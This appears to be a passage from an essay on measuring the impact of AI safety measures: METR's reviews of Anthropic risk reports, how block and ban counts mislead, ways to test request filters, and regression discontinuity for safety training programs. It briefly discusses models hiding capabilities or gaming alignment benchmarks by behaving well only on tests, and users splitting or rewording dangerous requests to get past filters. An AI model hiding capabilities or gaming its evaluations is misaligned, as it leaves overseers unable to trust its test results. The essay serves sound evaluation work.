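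METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes, mostly to wording, and METR kept its conclusions. The limitations listed in Anthropic's own report include the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

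If the risk is low because the models are limited, each more capable model needs a new assessment. METR's reviews of a different risk, that models might automate research, show how soon a new assessment can be needed. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but it found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and relied partly on other evidence that the model was incapable of such work. By November, METR still considered the catastrophic risk low but thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

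A company can measure what its safeguards contribute even if its current models never attempt serious harm. Researchers can instruct or train a model to attempt a harmful action in a closed environment, then compare how often it succeeds with and without monitoring. The result depends on how well the test model imitates a future model that hides its aims.

Alignment training is harder to assess because a model may learn to behave well only on tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks the company reports. Comparing copies of a model with and without the training won't answer this question if both are tested on the same benchmark. The evaluator needs tests that don't resemble the training.

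### Blocked requests and banned accounts

Companies also report how many harmful requests they blocked or how many accounts they banned. The number of blocked requests is

harmful requests × share caught + harmless requests × share wrongly blocked.

In the earlier example, the new model receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. If the filter catches 800 of those and also blocks 4,995 harmless requests, the company can report 5,795 blocks. That number would double if traffic doubled, even though the filter would be no better. It would also rise if the filter blocked more harmless requests. But if the filter discouraged four-fifths of the harmful requests, the total would fall by 11%, to 5,155, and this large reduction in harmful requests would look like a slight decline in the filter's performance.

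Even the 800 correct blocks greatly overstate the filter's impact. Without the filter, the model would have refused 970 of the 1,000 harmful requests and answered 30. With the filter, 20 still get answers, so the filter prevented 10 harmful answers. It blocked 81% of the requests the model would have refused anyway but only a third of the ones it would have answered. This happens when the filter and the model miss the same kinds of requests, such as ones that split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts.

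People who are blocked may also go elsewhere, as members of the JTPA control group did when they found training at other providers. If a filter denies ten people a harmful answer and six of them get an equally useful one from a rival's model, it has prevented ten harmful answers from this company but only four overall. The company might reasonably use the first figure to judge its own conduct, but a government needs the second. Delaying the people who go elsewhere also has some value, and the answer they find may be less useful.

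Bans are even harder to interpret, because one person can open many accounts. A company that bans the same person ten times reports ten bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company saw and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). This is evidence that some people may try, but estimating the harm prevented would also require knowing what they would have done without the model's help and whether they could have carried out the rest of the plan. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, but more skilled users might gain more.

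Block counts are more useful for noticing that a filter has stopped working. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its classifiers, the models that filter requests, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post on the report. A chart of blocks per thousand requests for each product might reveal such a gap within days if the gap affects a large enough share of traffic.

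### Testing a filter

A company can estimate a filter's impact offline by running the model without the filter on stored requests, in a closed environment, and grading the answers. It then checks which harmful answers the filter would have prevented. The sample has to include requests the filter passed as well as ones it blocked, or the company won't find the harmful answers the filter missed.

Finding those misses is difficult because they are rare. In the example, about 994,000 requests pass the filter and 20 lead to harmful answers. If reviewers check 10,000 of these requests at random, there is an 82% chance that they will find none. Finding none would still be consistent with about 300 harmful answers in the whole set. The company can improve its chances by checking more of the requests that a second, independent filter flags as suspicious, and giving each a lower weight in the estimate.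 It can also write its own harmful requests, though these may not resemble what real users send.

Offline tests also don't measure how people react to refusals. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the request until it passes, so a filter that stops a third of the dangerous requests in a stored dataset may stop a smaller share once it is deployed.

Withholding the filter at random would capture these reactions. That is acceptable where a mistake does little damage, as with a filter for spam or mild insults. The company should randomize users instead of requests, because a blocked user may try again. If 0.5% of users complain about harmful answers with the filter and 1% would complain without it, the trial needs about 4,700 users per group.

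A company should not withhold a filter for weapons instructions in this way. But it could randomly assign users to one of two filters it considers equally safe, to learn which annoys fewer legitimate users. It could also have experts review a random sample of blocked requests and release the harmless ones. Neither test measures how much harm the filters prevent compared with having no filter.

Many filters give each request a risk score and block those above a cutoff. Requests just above and just below the cutoff are probably very similar, so the company can compare what users do after each, such as giving up, rewording or leaving. The comparison adds no risk, but its results apply only to borderline requests.

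### Training safety researchers

A cutoff can also help evaluate programs that train AI safety researchers. These programs often report how many of their alumni work in the field, a placement rate with the same weakness as JTPA's. The programs choose promising applicants, and people apply because they already want to work on safety. Many might have ended up in the field anyway, much as some people in the Job Corps control group earned diplomas without enrolling in the program.

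Asking alumni what they would have done otherwise is easy but unreliable. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed, which is much simpler to estimate than an alternative career.

Programs that score their applicants can measure their impact better by comparing people just above the admission cutoff with people just below it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a program admits everyone who scores at least 70, and 75% of all its alumni work on safety two years later. The table shows the results near the cutoff.

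| Application score | Admitted | Working on safety two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 42% |
| 65–69 | No | 48% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 62% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 68% |

People with higher scores are more likely to work on safety whether or not they get in. On each side of the cutoff, the share working on safety rises by 6 points from one score band to the next. Extending the two trends to the cutoff gives 51% for rejected applicants and 59% for admitted ones, so admission adds about 8 points, far less than one might infer from the 75% placement rate.

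Some admitted applicants decline, and some rejected ones get in later from a waiting list. Suppose crossing the cutoff raises the chance of attending by 80 percentage points instead of 100. Dividing the 8-point effect of crossing the cutoff by 0.8 then gives a 10-point effect of attending. This is the same correction used for dropout in the JTPA trial. The 10-point estimate would be too high if an offer alone impressed employers.

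The comparison is fair only if applicants just above and below the cutoff are alike. If staff raise the scores of favorites who would otherwise narrowly miss, the two groups differ from the start. Unusually many scores just above 70 would be a warning sign. The program also has to track rejected applicants as thoroughly as alumni, who are more likely to answer its surveys. Checking public job records for both groups would reduce this problem.

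The larger obstacle is sample size. Detecting an 8-point effect in a simple randomized trial takes about 600 people in each group. The cutoff comparison needs about four times as many near the cutoff, because the analyst must also estimate the trend on each side. With 150 people on each side, the estimate would have a standard error of about 11 points. To learn much, most programs would have to pool several years of applicants or join with other programs. They could also admit borderline applicants by lottery, which would give a more precise estimate from the same number of people.

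Both designs estimate the effect on borderline applicants. The strongest applicants may gain less because they would have found good jobs anyway, or more because they learn faster. Rejected applicants can also join another program, so the estimate measures what this program adds beyond the alternatives.

A job in the field is also only an early outcome. If an alumnus takes a post that an equally good candidate would have filled, the program has changed one person's career without adding a researcher. A funder who wants more safety research would need to know how many posts go unfilled for lack of good candidates, and how the alumni's work compares with the work of those who would otherwise have been hired.
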